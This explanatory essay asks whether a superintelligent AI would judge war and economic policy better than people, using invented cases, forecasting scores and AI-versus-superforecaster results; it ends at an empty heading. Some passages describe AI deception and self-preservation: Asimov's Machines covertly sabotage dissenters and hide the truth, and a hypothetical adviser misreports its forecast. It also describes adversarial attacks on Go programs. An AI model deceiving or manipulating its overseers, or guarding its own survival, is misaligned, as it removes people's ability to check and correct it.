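# Would a superintelligent system judge war and economics better than people do, and what should people do when they disagree with it?

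## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. If anyone built one, governments would presumably ask it about war and the economy, and some of its answers would be unwelcome. Ministers already take advice they cannot fully check from intelligence services and central banks, and they sometimes overrule it. A superintelligent adviser could be so much more capable than people that no one could find any mistakes in its reasoning. Would its analysis be better than people's? How far should someone who disagrees with it change their mind? If the system is right, what do people still have to decide?

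### Two invented cases

The answers depend a good deal on what the disagreement is about, so two cases with figures will help. The cases and their figures are all invented.

In the war case, a country has fought a larger neighbour for three years. The neighbour's army holds one province of 900,000 people. The government consults a superintelligent system, which advises accepting a ceasefire that cedes the province. The system predicts that the front line will stay within 20 kilometres of its present position for another year. It estimates that fighting for two more years would cause the country 60,000 more deaths than a ceasefire and have a 15% chance of regaining the province, and that a ceasefire would have a 70% chance of lasting five years. Two-thirds of citizens reject the advice. So do many retired generals and scholars of the region, who think the neighbour will use the ceasefire to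 rearm.

In the economic case, a city caps the rent on 200,000 flats, half of all its rented homes. The system advises the council to end the cap over four years. It expects the number of rented homes to fall by a tenth over the next ten years if the cap stays. It estimates that ending the cap would leave the city with 50,000 more rented homes by then than keeping it would, and with lower rents for newcomers. It also estimates that ending the cap would force 25,000 households out of their homes. Most residents want to keep the cap. Many housing researchers agree with them, arguing that the new flats will come late and go to the well-off.

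### The four parts of a policy conclusion

The advice "Sign the ceasefire" depends on at least three claims, and a person can reject the advice by rejecting any one of them.

| Part | War case | Economic case |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: what will happen if present policy goes on | The front line will hardly move for a year | The stock of rented homes will shrink by a tenth in ten years |
| Causal estimate: what each option would bring about | Fighting on: 60,000 more deaths and a 15% chance of regaining the province. Ceasefire: a 70% chance of five years' peace | Ending the cap: 50,000 more rented homes than keeping it, and 25,000 households forced to move |
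| Weighing of values: how much each result matters | The lives saved matter more than the province and the people in it | Cheaper homes for newcomers matter more than security for present tenants |
| Recommendation: what to do | Accept the ceasefire | End the cap over four years |

Disagreement about the forecast is the easiest to settle, because people can check the forecast against what happens. For example, a general who expects the enemy's army to collapse in the spring can see by the end of spring whether it did.

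The causal estimate is harder because it compares two futures, and the city will see only one of them. Suppose the council keeps the cap and the stock of rented homes shrinks by a tenth, as the system forecast. The cap may still not be the reason. Perhaps interest rates rose and nobody built anything. An adviser with a good forecasting record could therefore still have a poor grasp of what policies do.

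Someone can also accept every figure and still refuse. In the war case, a 15% chance of freeing 900,000 people means 135,000 freed on average. With 60,000 deaths, that is a little over two people freed for each death. One citizen will think that far too few to justify the deaths. Another will hold that a state may not hand its own people to an occupier, whatever the odds, and more data about troop movements will not change her mind.

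Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) faced the same difficulty in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* when they asked what good policy would look like in a world with superintelligence. Some ideologies put economic equality at the centre of policy and others give it little weight, and the three researchers did not want to choose between them. They asked instead how the special circumstances of a superintelligent economy should change X, the emphasis a person now puts on equality, so that the result is a function of X. They acknowledge that this method works only where the circumstances push many different ideologies in a similar direction, but it shows that much policy analysis can go ahead without agreement on values. A superintelligence's skill at forecasting would not settle the separate question of whether it could also weigh values better than people do.

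The recommendation can go wrong even when the other parts are sound, because the list of options it chooses from may be incomplete. A citizen may want a ceasefire that freezes the front line without giving up the legal claim to the province, and a tenants' group may want the city to build the missing flats itself. Two people with the same figures and the same values may also disagree about whether to accept a 70% chance of five years' peace when it comes with a 30% chance of another war within that time, perhaps against a stronger enemy.

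People can easily argue about the wrong part. A general who cannot bear to lose the province will be tempted to attack the casualty figures, because disputing figures seems more respectable. If he really objects to how the values were weighed, the argument about casualties would not change his mind, whether he won or lost it.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term widely known. In the version Wikipedia quotes, a superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz is not a superintelligence, because although it plays far better than people, it can do nothing else.

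Bostrom's wording has changed over the years. In 1997, he listed "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the things at which such an intellect would be much smarter than the best human brains, according to an encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. A system that was wise by definition would presumably be good at weighing lives against territory, which would settle part of the dispute about war in advance. Bostrom's later wording does not guarantee that the system would be wise.

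The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture at Gresham College that Bostrom himself concedes that his preliminary definition is vague. "Virtually all" leaves room for exceptions, which could include war or economics. More importantly, the definition compares the system only with humans. If the best human analysts are bad at predicting how wars end, a system could be much better than any of them and still be wrong much of the time.

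According to *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, an analysis by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar, describing a system that would consistently outperform whole teams of specialists in almost every field, including research that now takes years. This comparison is more useful for the two cases because governments and large cities rely on staffs, not on a single adviser.

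No known system meets either standard. In late November 2026, Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* still called superintelligence hypothetical and described current systems as strong in mathematics and coding but prone to basic errors in long projects. Forecasts of how far off such a system is vary widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that AI does far worse on real research work than such forecasts assume.

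### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

To compare a system's judgement with a person's, one needs a way to keep score.

A credence is the probability that a person or system gives to a claim. In the war case, the system's credence that a ceasefire would last five years is 70%, and a retired general's might be 20%. A single outcome cannot show which of them judged better. If the ceasefire lasts, that counts somewhat in the system's favour, but events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five.

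Over many forecasts the picture gets clearer. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures accuracy more fully. For each question, take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Square the gap, then average over all the questions:

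Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version gives exactly double these numbers for yes-or-no questions, so scores from different publications are not always comparable.)

Suppose 20 ceasefires begin and 14 last five years. Ana knows that about 70% of ceasefires last and gives 70% to every one. Her score is (14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21. Ben looks at each ceasefire more closely and gives 90% to ten of them, of which nine last, and 50% to the other ten, of which five last. His score is (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.5²) / 20 = 0.17. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben is the better forecaster because he can tell some of the safe ceasefires from the doubtful ones. Carla gives 95% to all 20. She scores about 0.27, which is worse than if she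 had answered 50% every time.

Calibration alone is therefore fairly easy to achieve, since Ana has it without knowing anything about any particular war. The Brier score only works for questions that have a clear answer by some date, so it tests forecasts. It bears on causal estimates indirectly at best, and it can't measure how well someone weighs values.

### Deferring in belief and obeying in action

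To defer is to adopt another's judgement because it is theirs. A general defers if he raises his estimate of casualties because the system's estimate is higher, without being able to see why. If he works through the system's reasoning and agrees with it, he has not deferred, because he is relying on his own judgement. Deference also comes in degrees. If the general's estimate for the ceasefire is 20% and the system's is 70%, he defers partly by moving to 45% and completely by moving to 70%.

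Obedience concerns what a person does, while deference concerns what a person believes, and either can occur without the other. A councillor in the economic case might defer to the system by accepting all its conclusions about the rent cap, including that the city would be better off without it, and still vote to keep the cap because she promised her voters that she would. A minister in the war case might think the system mistaken but obey it by signing the ceasefire, because the cabinet agreed beforehand to follow its advice.

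Proposals about superintelligence often concern only whether to trust its beliefs or only whether to give it power. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises Bostrom's principle of that name as a rule to defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible. The principle is based on the idea that the system's beliefs are likely to be true. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and wants well-tested AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions themselves. A person could accept Bostrom's principle without agreeing to give AI systems that power.

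### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov explored much of this question in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict". It is set in 2052, when four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world economy. War and unemployment have almost disappeared. The Machines obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots from harming people.

Then small things start to go wrong. Steel output is 20,000 tons too high, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain produces too little. Stephen Byerley, the politician who heads the world government, asks the director of research at the manufacturer U.S. Robots to check the Machines and learns that no human can. Each Machine came from ten rounds of design, in each of which a computer designed a more complex successor. Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the extra steel and get the reply "The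 matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley notes that several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a movement that resents the Machines, and concludes that they ignored good advice. He plans to outlaw the Society, but Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that would be useless. The Machines use every act of disobedience as data for the next problem, so they can shift their advice by just enough that a manager who departs from it still produces the result they wanted. She thinks the Machines caused the failures deliberately, to remove their opponents from their positions while doing as little harm as possible. She believes they do this because they now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and count their own survival as something humanity needs.

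In this world, refusing to obey changes nothing. Byerley calls the idea horrible, and Calvin answers that it may be wonderful. Bentham's Bulldog opens the essay on handing over decisions with this exchange. Calvin admits that she is guessing, and says the Machines would keep the truth from her if knowing it would harm people. The official who runs Europe also raises the question of how to weigh values. She complains that a Machine can only tell her region to do what will be best for it, and asks, "But what is best for us?" Calvin's reply, in effect, is that only the Machines know.

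Almost nobody in the story doubts that the Machines are the better analysts. The official in charge of the North describes their one real limit, which is grading cotton. Experienced buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and sometimes touching it with the tongue. They cannot explain how they do it, and no chemist has worked out what they are testing, so nobody can give the Machine the data it would need, and the buyers keep their jobs.

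## What makes one analyst better than another

Asimov's Machines are better analysts than any person, but a cotton buyer can judge a bale that they can't. Calling one analyst better than another often hides differences like this, and three of them matter to someone who disagrees with a superintelligent adviser.

### Three meanings of "superior"

An analyst can be better than people and still not be very accurate. Take Ana's 20 ceasefires again, and suppose that the best human experts score 0.22 on them and a system scores 0.19. The system beats every expert, but it is only slightly better than Ana, who scored 0.21 just by giving 70% to every ceasefire. Some of the system's remaining error may be impossible for anyone to remove with the information available. A minister who hears that the system outperforms all human experts also needs its score to tell how accurate its forecasts are.

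An analyst who is better on average may not be better on a particular question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecaster that tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a betting market on world events, and underconfident on questions from the statistics database DBnomics. A single average score would not show this difference. In the war case, the system's record may come mostly from forecasts of elections and share prices, and its forecasts of wars may be much worse.

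Being good at forecasting also doesn't guarantee being good at judging what a policy would cause. For example, councils may tend to end rent caps when builders are already trying to buy land. A system that has learned this pattern will forecast those cities' housing stock well, but it may still credit the end of the caps with homes that would have been built anyway.

### Epistemic efficiency

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much stricter standard than being better, which he called efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines an analyst as epistemically efficient relative to you, in some field, if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong, or by how much. The same analyst may be efficient relative to a newspaper reader but not relative to a retired general.

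Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact number, but you should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because the system could use any reasoning that led you to expect this and would already have lowered its estimate.

His main comparison is with the prices of heavily traded shares. Anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of large American companies is mistaken. Prices do jump, and in that sense the market is often wrong. But if traders could tell beforehand which way a price would jump, their buying or selling would already have moved it.

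The general who disagrees with the system about the ceasefire is therefore in an awkward position, because he has to claim that its forecast errs in a particular direction. The system gives the ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting five years. If it lasts, the forecast was 30 points too low, and if it fails, 70 points too high. Someone who also believes 70% expects an average error of 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 70 = 0. She knows the forecast will miss by at least 30 points, but she doesn't expect it to be too high or too low on average. The general believes the chance is 20%, so he expects an average error of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 70 = +50, which means he is claiming that the system is 50 points too optimistic.

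If the system is efficient relative to him, he cannot know that its estimate is probably wrong in the direction he claims, even though it may well be wrong. Pointing out that the neighbour could use the ceasefire to rearm does not help him, since the system's estimate presumably already accounts for that. To keep his 20%, he has to deny that the system is efficient relative to him, for example because he has information about the neighbour's army that the system lacks.

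### Testing for efficiency

People can test such a denial wherever they have enough scored forecasts. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when a second forecaster can improve on a first. Call the first forecast g, the second f and the outcome y, and move the first forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the second. The fraction that gives the best Brier score is

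λ = −average of (f − g)(g − y) / average of (f − g)²

The top line measures whether the second forecaster's disagreements line up with the first one's errors. If they do, the second forecaster is useful even if he is much worse overall. Otherwise, λ is zero and no correction of this simple kind will help.

Suppose the system, like Ana, gives 70% to all 20 ceasefires and scores 0.21. A pessimistic general gives 50% to ten of them, nine of which last, and 10% to the other ten, five of which last. He scores 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time. But the formula gives λ = 0.2, and moving the system's forecasts a fifth of the way towards his improves its score to about 0.20. The system is perfectly calibrated but not efficient relative to the general, because his forecasts, though far too low, separate the safer ceasefires from the doubtful ones.

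With real forecasts too, adding a less accurate forecaster can improve the combined result. Tiwari and colleagues took 4,974 questions on which a market, a crowd or a statistical model had already given a probability, and gave them to four fairly small language models. The best model did 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet combining the models with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. On a later set of 1,173 questions the gain was about as large, but too uncertain to count as confirmation. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found the same pattern with a stronger system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the AI scored 0.126, the market 0.111 and a mixture of the two 0.106, where lower is better.

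The prices were therefore not efficient even relative to a less accurate forecaster. They seem to come closer to efficiency when more people take part. Tiwari and colleagues' method gave the language models a weight of 0.20 in the quietest quarter of markets and crowds, and 0.03 in the busiest. That fits the idea that many traders leave little for anyone else to add, although the data show only a correlation.

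The AI was the weaker party in these studies, but the same formula would apply if people were the weaker party, as they would be with a superintelligence. A housing researcher with a worse record than the system would still be worth hearing if her past disagreements with it had tended to point to its mistakes.

### Instrumental efficiency and the chess comparison

The other kind of efficiency, instrumental efficiency, concerns choosing what to do. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Yudkowsky's standard example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone claims that it would follow strategy X, and you can think of a strategy Y that would make more paperclips, you should conclude that it won't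 follow X. If it does, either Y has a flaw you missed or X works better than you thought.

The same reasoning applies to the citizen who wants a ceasefire that freezes the front line without giving up the legal claim to the province. If the system had exactly her goals and was instrumentally efficient relative to her, she would have to conclude that her plan had a hidden flaw. Perhaps the neighbour would never sign it, or ceding the province would gain more than she can see.

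Share prices offer no precedent for this, because a price does not choose between options. As Arbital points out, nobody knows how to get a well-traded market to design a nuclear power plant by spending $100 million on it. Companies do make such choices, but often badly. A company's share price may jump when the company drops a policy that traders had known for years to be a mistake. The policy lasted because the traders had no way to profit by correcting it.

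Yudkowsky's best comparison is with chess. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient. If it makes a strange move, she should expect the move to turn out well, because the program will not make a mistake that she could recognise. He does not extend this to humanity as a whole, since a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move.

Research on the board game Go suggests that even this limited claim can fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. The attacker is otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it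 to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo is much better than any human on average, but in these positions it makes a blunder that an amateur can understand and avoid. The researchers tested only Go programs, so the comparison may still hold for chess. An opponent also has to steer the game towards the weak spot, but an enemy in a war has a strong reason to look for one.

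### Would a superintelligence be efficient at everything?

A reader's comment on the Arbital entry gives a short argument that it would. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because if it knew of a bias it would correct it.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose people could predict a remaining error in the system's forecasts. The system could predict it too, by the second premise, and would already have corrected it, by the first. So no such error remains, and the system is efficient at every task.

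Current AI gives some reason to doubt the first premise. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. Changing the models' instructions did little to stop this. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%, worked better and improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). The researchers took the √3 from earlier work instead of fitting it to their questions, so they predicted the direction of the errors in advance.

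That weakness may already be disappearing. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same type of correction to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and made them slightly worse. But they also found that the forecasts contradict each other. A model might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%. The team trained a fairly small language model to read groups of related forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the contradictions by more than 80%.

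An analyst can know that a forecast is flawed without knowing how to fix it. If the system in the war case gave a 15% chance of regaining the whole province and a 12% chance of regaining at least half of it, the two numbers would plainly contradict each other, but an analyst would still need to work out which one to change. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training, it removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse.

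Go programs have been even harder to fix. KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the new version stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further and raised its win rate from zero to 92%. Such attacks worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. Variants of the ring attack also beat a KataGo network that they had put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a Go program that they had built on a different type of neural network.

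A defender of the premise can reply that in all these cases people had identified the flaw and the AI had not. A superintelligence that detected its own hedging could correct for it with the √3 formula. That seems right for simple biases, but the Go results suggest that some flaws are much harder to remove than to describe.

The second premise has a logical problem, because a system could be better than people at predicting its own errors on average and still miss a few that people catch. The proof works only if the system is at least as good as people on every question, which is a much stronger claim. Adding "by definition" does not help, because then nobody can know that a particular system is a superintelligence without checking that it meets this standard.

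The premise also fails where people know something the system does not. If the general has private knowledge of the neighbour's army, he can remove his advantage over the system by telling it what he knows, but Asimov's cotton buyers could not put their knowledge into words.

The argument makes it reasonable to expect efficiency from a system that is far enough ahead of people and has all their information. It can't establish that a particular system is efficient about a particular war.

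Another commenter on the Arbital page objects that few arguments about superintelligence need to assume efficiency. The commenter takes efficiency to mean being "smarter in every way", while the systems people usually discuss are smarter than humans only in some ways. A respondent agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs, but defends it as an extremely plausible result of enough raw cognitive power. The respondent also assumes that a program with superhuman skill at chess must be efficient at chess. That inference isn't reliable in general, because KataGo is superhuman at Go without being efficient at it.

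### What efficiency leaves open

An efficient analyst can be wrong. Even if the system in the war case is efficient relative to everyone, its forecast leaves a 30% chance that the ceasefire fails within five years. Efficiency also means little when nobody knows much about the subject. If nobody could tell which ceasefires were more likely to last, Ana would be efficient relative to all of humanity just by saying 70% every time.

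Even if a system's estimates are efficient, people may not be able to trust what it tells them. A system that wanted the war to end could estimate that the ceasefire had a 40% chance of lasting and report 70%. The general would then be right that 70% was too high, even though he could not have improved on the 40% estimate.

An efficient system also doesn't have to share anyone's aims. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing the paperclip maximiser as a time machine instead of a mind. The machine looks ahead to the result of every possible output and produces the one that leads to the most paperclips. Nobody could find a better way to make paperclips, but the machine would be no use to anyone who wanted something else. In the economic case, a system designed only to maximise the number of rented homes might be right that no other plan would produce more. A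 tenant could accept that and still oppose the plan, because the system gave no weight to the 25,000 households that would have to move.

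## How well AI forecasts wars, elections and prices

Even an efficient adviser would sometimes be wrong about wars and elections, because some of what decides them can't be known in advance. How much a superintelligence could improve on human forecasts depends on how much of their error better analysis could remove. AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions by late 2026, which provides some evidence on this.

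### The limit on any forecaster

Suppose an event has chance q given all the available information, and a forecaster says p. If the event happens, her Brier score is (1 − p)², and if it doesn't, p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero if she says exactly q. The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, which stays the same whatever she says and which no forecaster with the available information could remove. If a ceasefire really has a 70% chance of lasting five years, a perfect forecaster would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% would score 0.22, only 0.01 worse.

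The limit depends on the information available. A forecaster who knows only that 70% of ceasefires last can't expect to beat Ana's score of 0.21, but Ben beat it by looking at each ceasefire more closely. A system that read every document the neighbouring country publishes might lower the limit further, but it could not find in them a decision that the country's president has not yet made.

The limit can't be measured directly because nobody can observe q for a single war. A forecaster's long-run score shows only that the limit is no higher than that score, and showing that it is lower requires someone to get a lower score.

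A gap of 0.01 is hard to detect. If the perfect forecaster and the one who says 60% both answer 100 unrelated questions like this one, the worse forecaster gets the better score about 12% of the time. It takes about 340 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Small gains in accuracy can still be worth a lot to someone who makes many forecasts. Suppose a market sells contracts for 60 cents that pay $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 70%. Someone who buys one contract has a 30% chance of losing her money. If she buys 100 contracts on unrelated events, she spends $60, expects $70 back and has about a 1% chance of losing money overall. An insurer could therefore profit greatly from an adviser who forecasts slightly better than its staff. A government deciding whether to end its only war would gain much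 less from the same advantage.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their reasoning. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that AI could far surpass the best players. In forecasting, they consider the irreducible error (the error no forecaster could remove) to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit".

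In terms of the formula, they claim that (p − q)² is already tiny for a good team, so even a superintelligence would have little error left to remove.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but admits that he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposes waiting to see whether AI stops improving once it reaches the level of the best people. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too. If it keeps improving, people should worry that it will also surpass the best people at other skills. In July 2026, he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

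One reason to doubt the prediction is that people leave a lot of public information unused. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's system answered one question by reading election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board, and another by following Vatican newsletters. The system can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. He still thinks that AI lacks the feel for events that people get from living, but he considers that feel less important to forecasting than he once did. He argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time for analysis.

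Alur and colleagues tested a mixture of AI forecasts and market prices, and it beat the market. Unless that was luck, the result also suggests that the prices were not already as accurate as forecasts can be. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained teams, and those prices came from a betting crowd. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reasonably say that an improvement of 0.005 isn't meaningful, as they didn't specify how large a meaningful improvement would be.

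### How accuracy falls with time

The best evidence that most people could forecast more accurately comes from research on superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events have been among the most accurate in scored tournaments. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project that identified them. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports their team's 2015 finding that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

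Regular forecasters' long-range forecasts therefore contained a lot of avoidable error. But the superforecasters also became less accurate as the horizon grew. On the eve of an election, one candidate may have a 95% chance of winning, which makes the irreducible error about 0.05. Several years earlier, nobody knows who will stand, and each party's chance may be close to 50%, which makes the irreducible error about 0.25.

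Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for forecasts of wars. In the war case, the system forecasts that the front line will hardly move for a year, which is only a little longer than the 300 days in the study. It also gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting five years, which is about six times as long as the study's 300 days.

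### ForecastBench's claim of parity

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The rest come from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket. For these questions, the forecasters also see the platform's price from ten days before the deadline.

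The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The best system, Cassi AI's, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

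The AI systems and the superforecasters could be equally good, but these figures don't establish that, because a real difference is easy to miss with few questions. The institute notes that its results fit equal skill better than AI superiority.

AI did best on the database questions, where it helps to look up figures and work out how often things have happened before. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in a preliminary ranking. The institute considered the platform questions more significant, and these more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system had just become the first AI to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on them.

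The comparison is weakest on the human side, because thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems are answering different questions two years later. To compare them on platform questions, the institute subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's, and lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. This comparison is fair only if markets were as hard to beat on the 2024 questions as on the later ones. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by the start of December.

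Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in their staying ahead of AI, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* says that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and a randomised trial found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, with about eight people on each question instead of the usual 16 or more. Since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, a tie between AI and hurried individuals is only weak evidence against it.

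Good Judgment also doubts that the platform questions test judgement. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which can mostly be answered from climate data. And some models seem to copy the prices they are given. The institute earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

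### Do the forecasters beat the market price?

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined how much ForecastBench's entrants improve on market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the few that would look good by luck in so many tests.

This comparison uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the entrants saw. The price they saw was ten days older and less accurate. On 3,175 questions it scored 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer price (lower is better). A forecaster who copied the older price could therefore count as losing to the market. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published ranking did no better than copying the older price.

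Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Tested alone, each beats the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system. The institute singled out that system because it topped the ranking, and the top entry in a large field has usually benefited from luck as well as skill.

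The institute also runs simple language models with and without the market price. On its 0-to-100 index, where always answering 50% scores 50, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nearly all the models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse. Better systems such as Cassi's may add some skill of their own, but nobody has published the same test for them. Human forecasters also used the prices. One superforecaster wrote in their notes, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

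This matters for the war case because a government may have to judge a secret peace offer for which there is no market forecast. An AI's record of improving on crowd forecasts would be of little use there.

### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its tournaments include a live human team, which ForecastBench lacks. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the tournament that ran from January to April 2026.

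Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had chosen for their forecasting records, answered 99 questions on subjects from wars to petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so Good Judgment's objection that people worked alone doesn't apply. The AI systems, or bots, answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the tournament's other questions, so none was picked for being lucky on these 99. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

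For each question, Metaculus took the probability that each team had given to what actually happened and calculated

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means that the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that the bots would assign to the right answer if the professionals assigned it 70%.

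| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The team of professional forecasters beat the team of bots in spring 2026, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been the better team. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

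*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, found the teams even closer. If they were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance 93.5% of the time. Individual bots had also caught up, though professionals still took the top four places.

The table gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The bots improved enormously between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and then stayed almost exactly level with people, as they would if both were near the limit of forecasting accuracy. But the improvement from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from luck, and two seasons of results would look much the same if the bots were slowly overtaking people. We could distinguish the two explanations after a few more seasons, especially if the bots pull clearly ahead.

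### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

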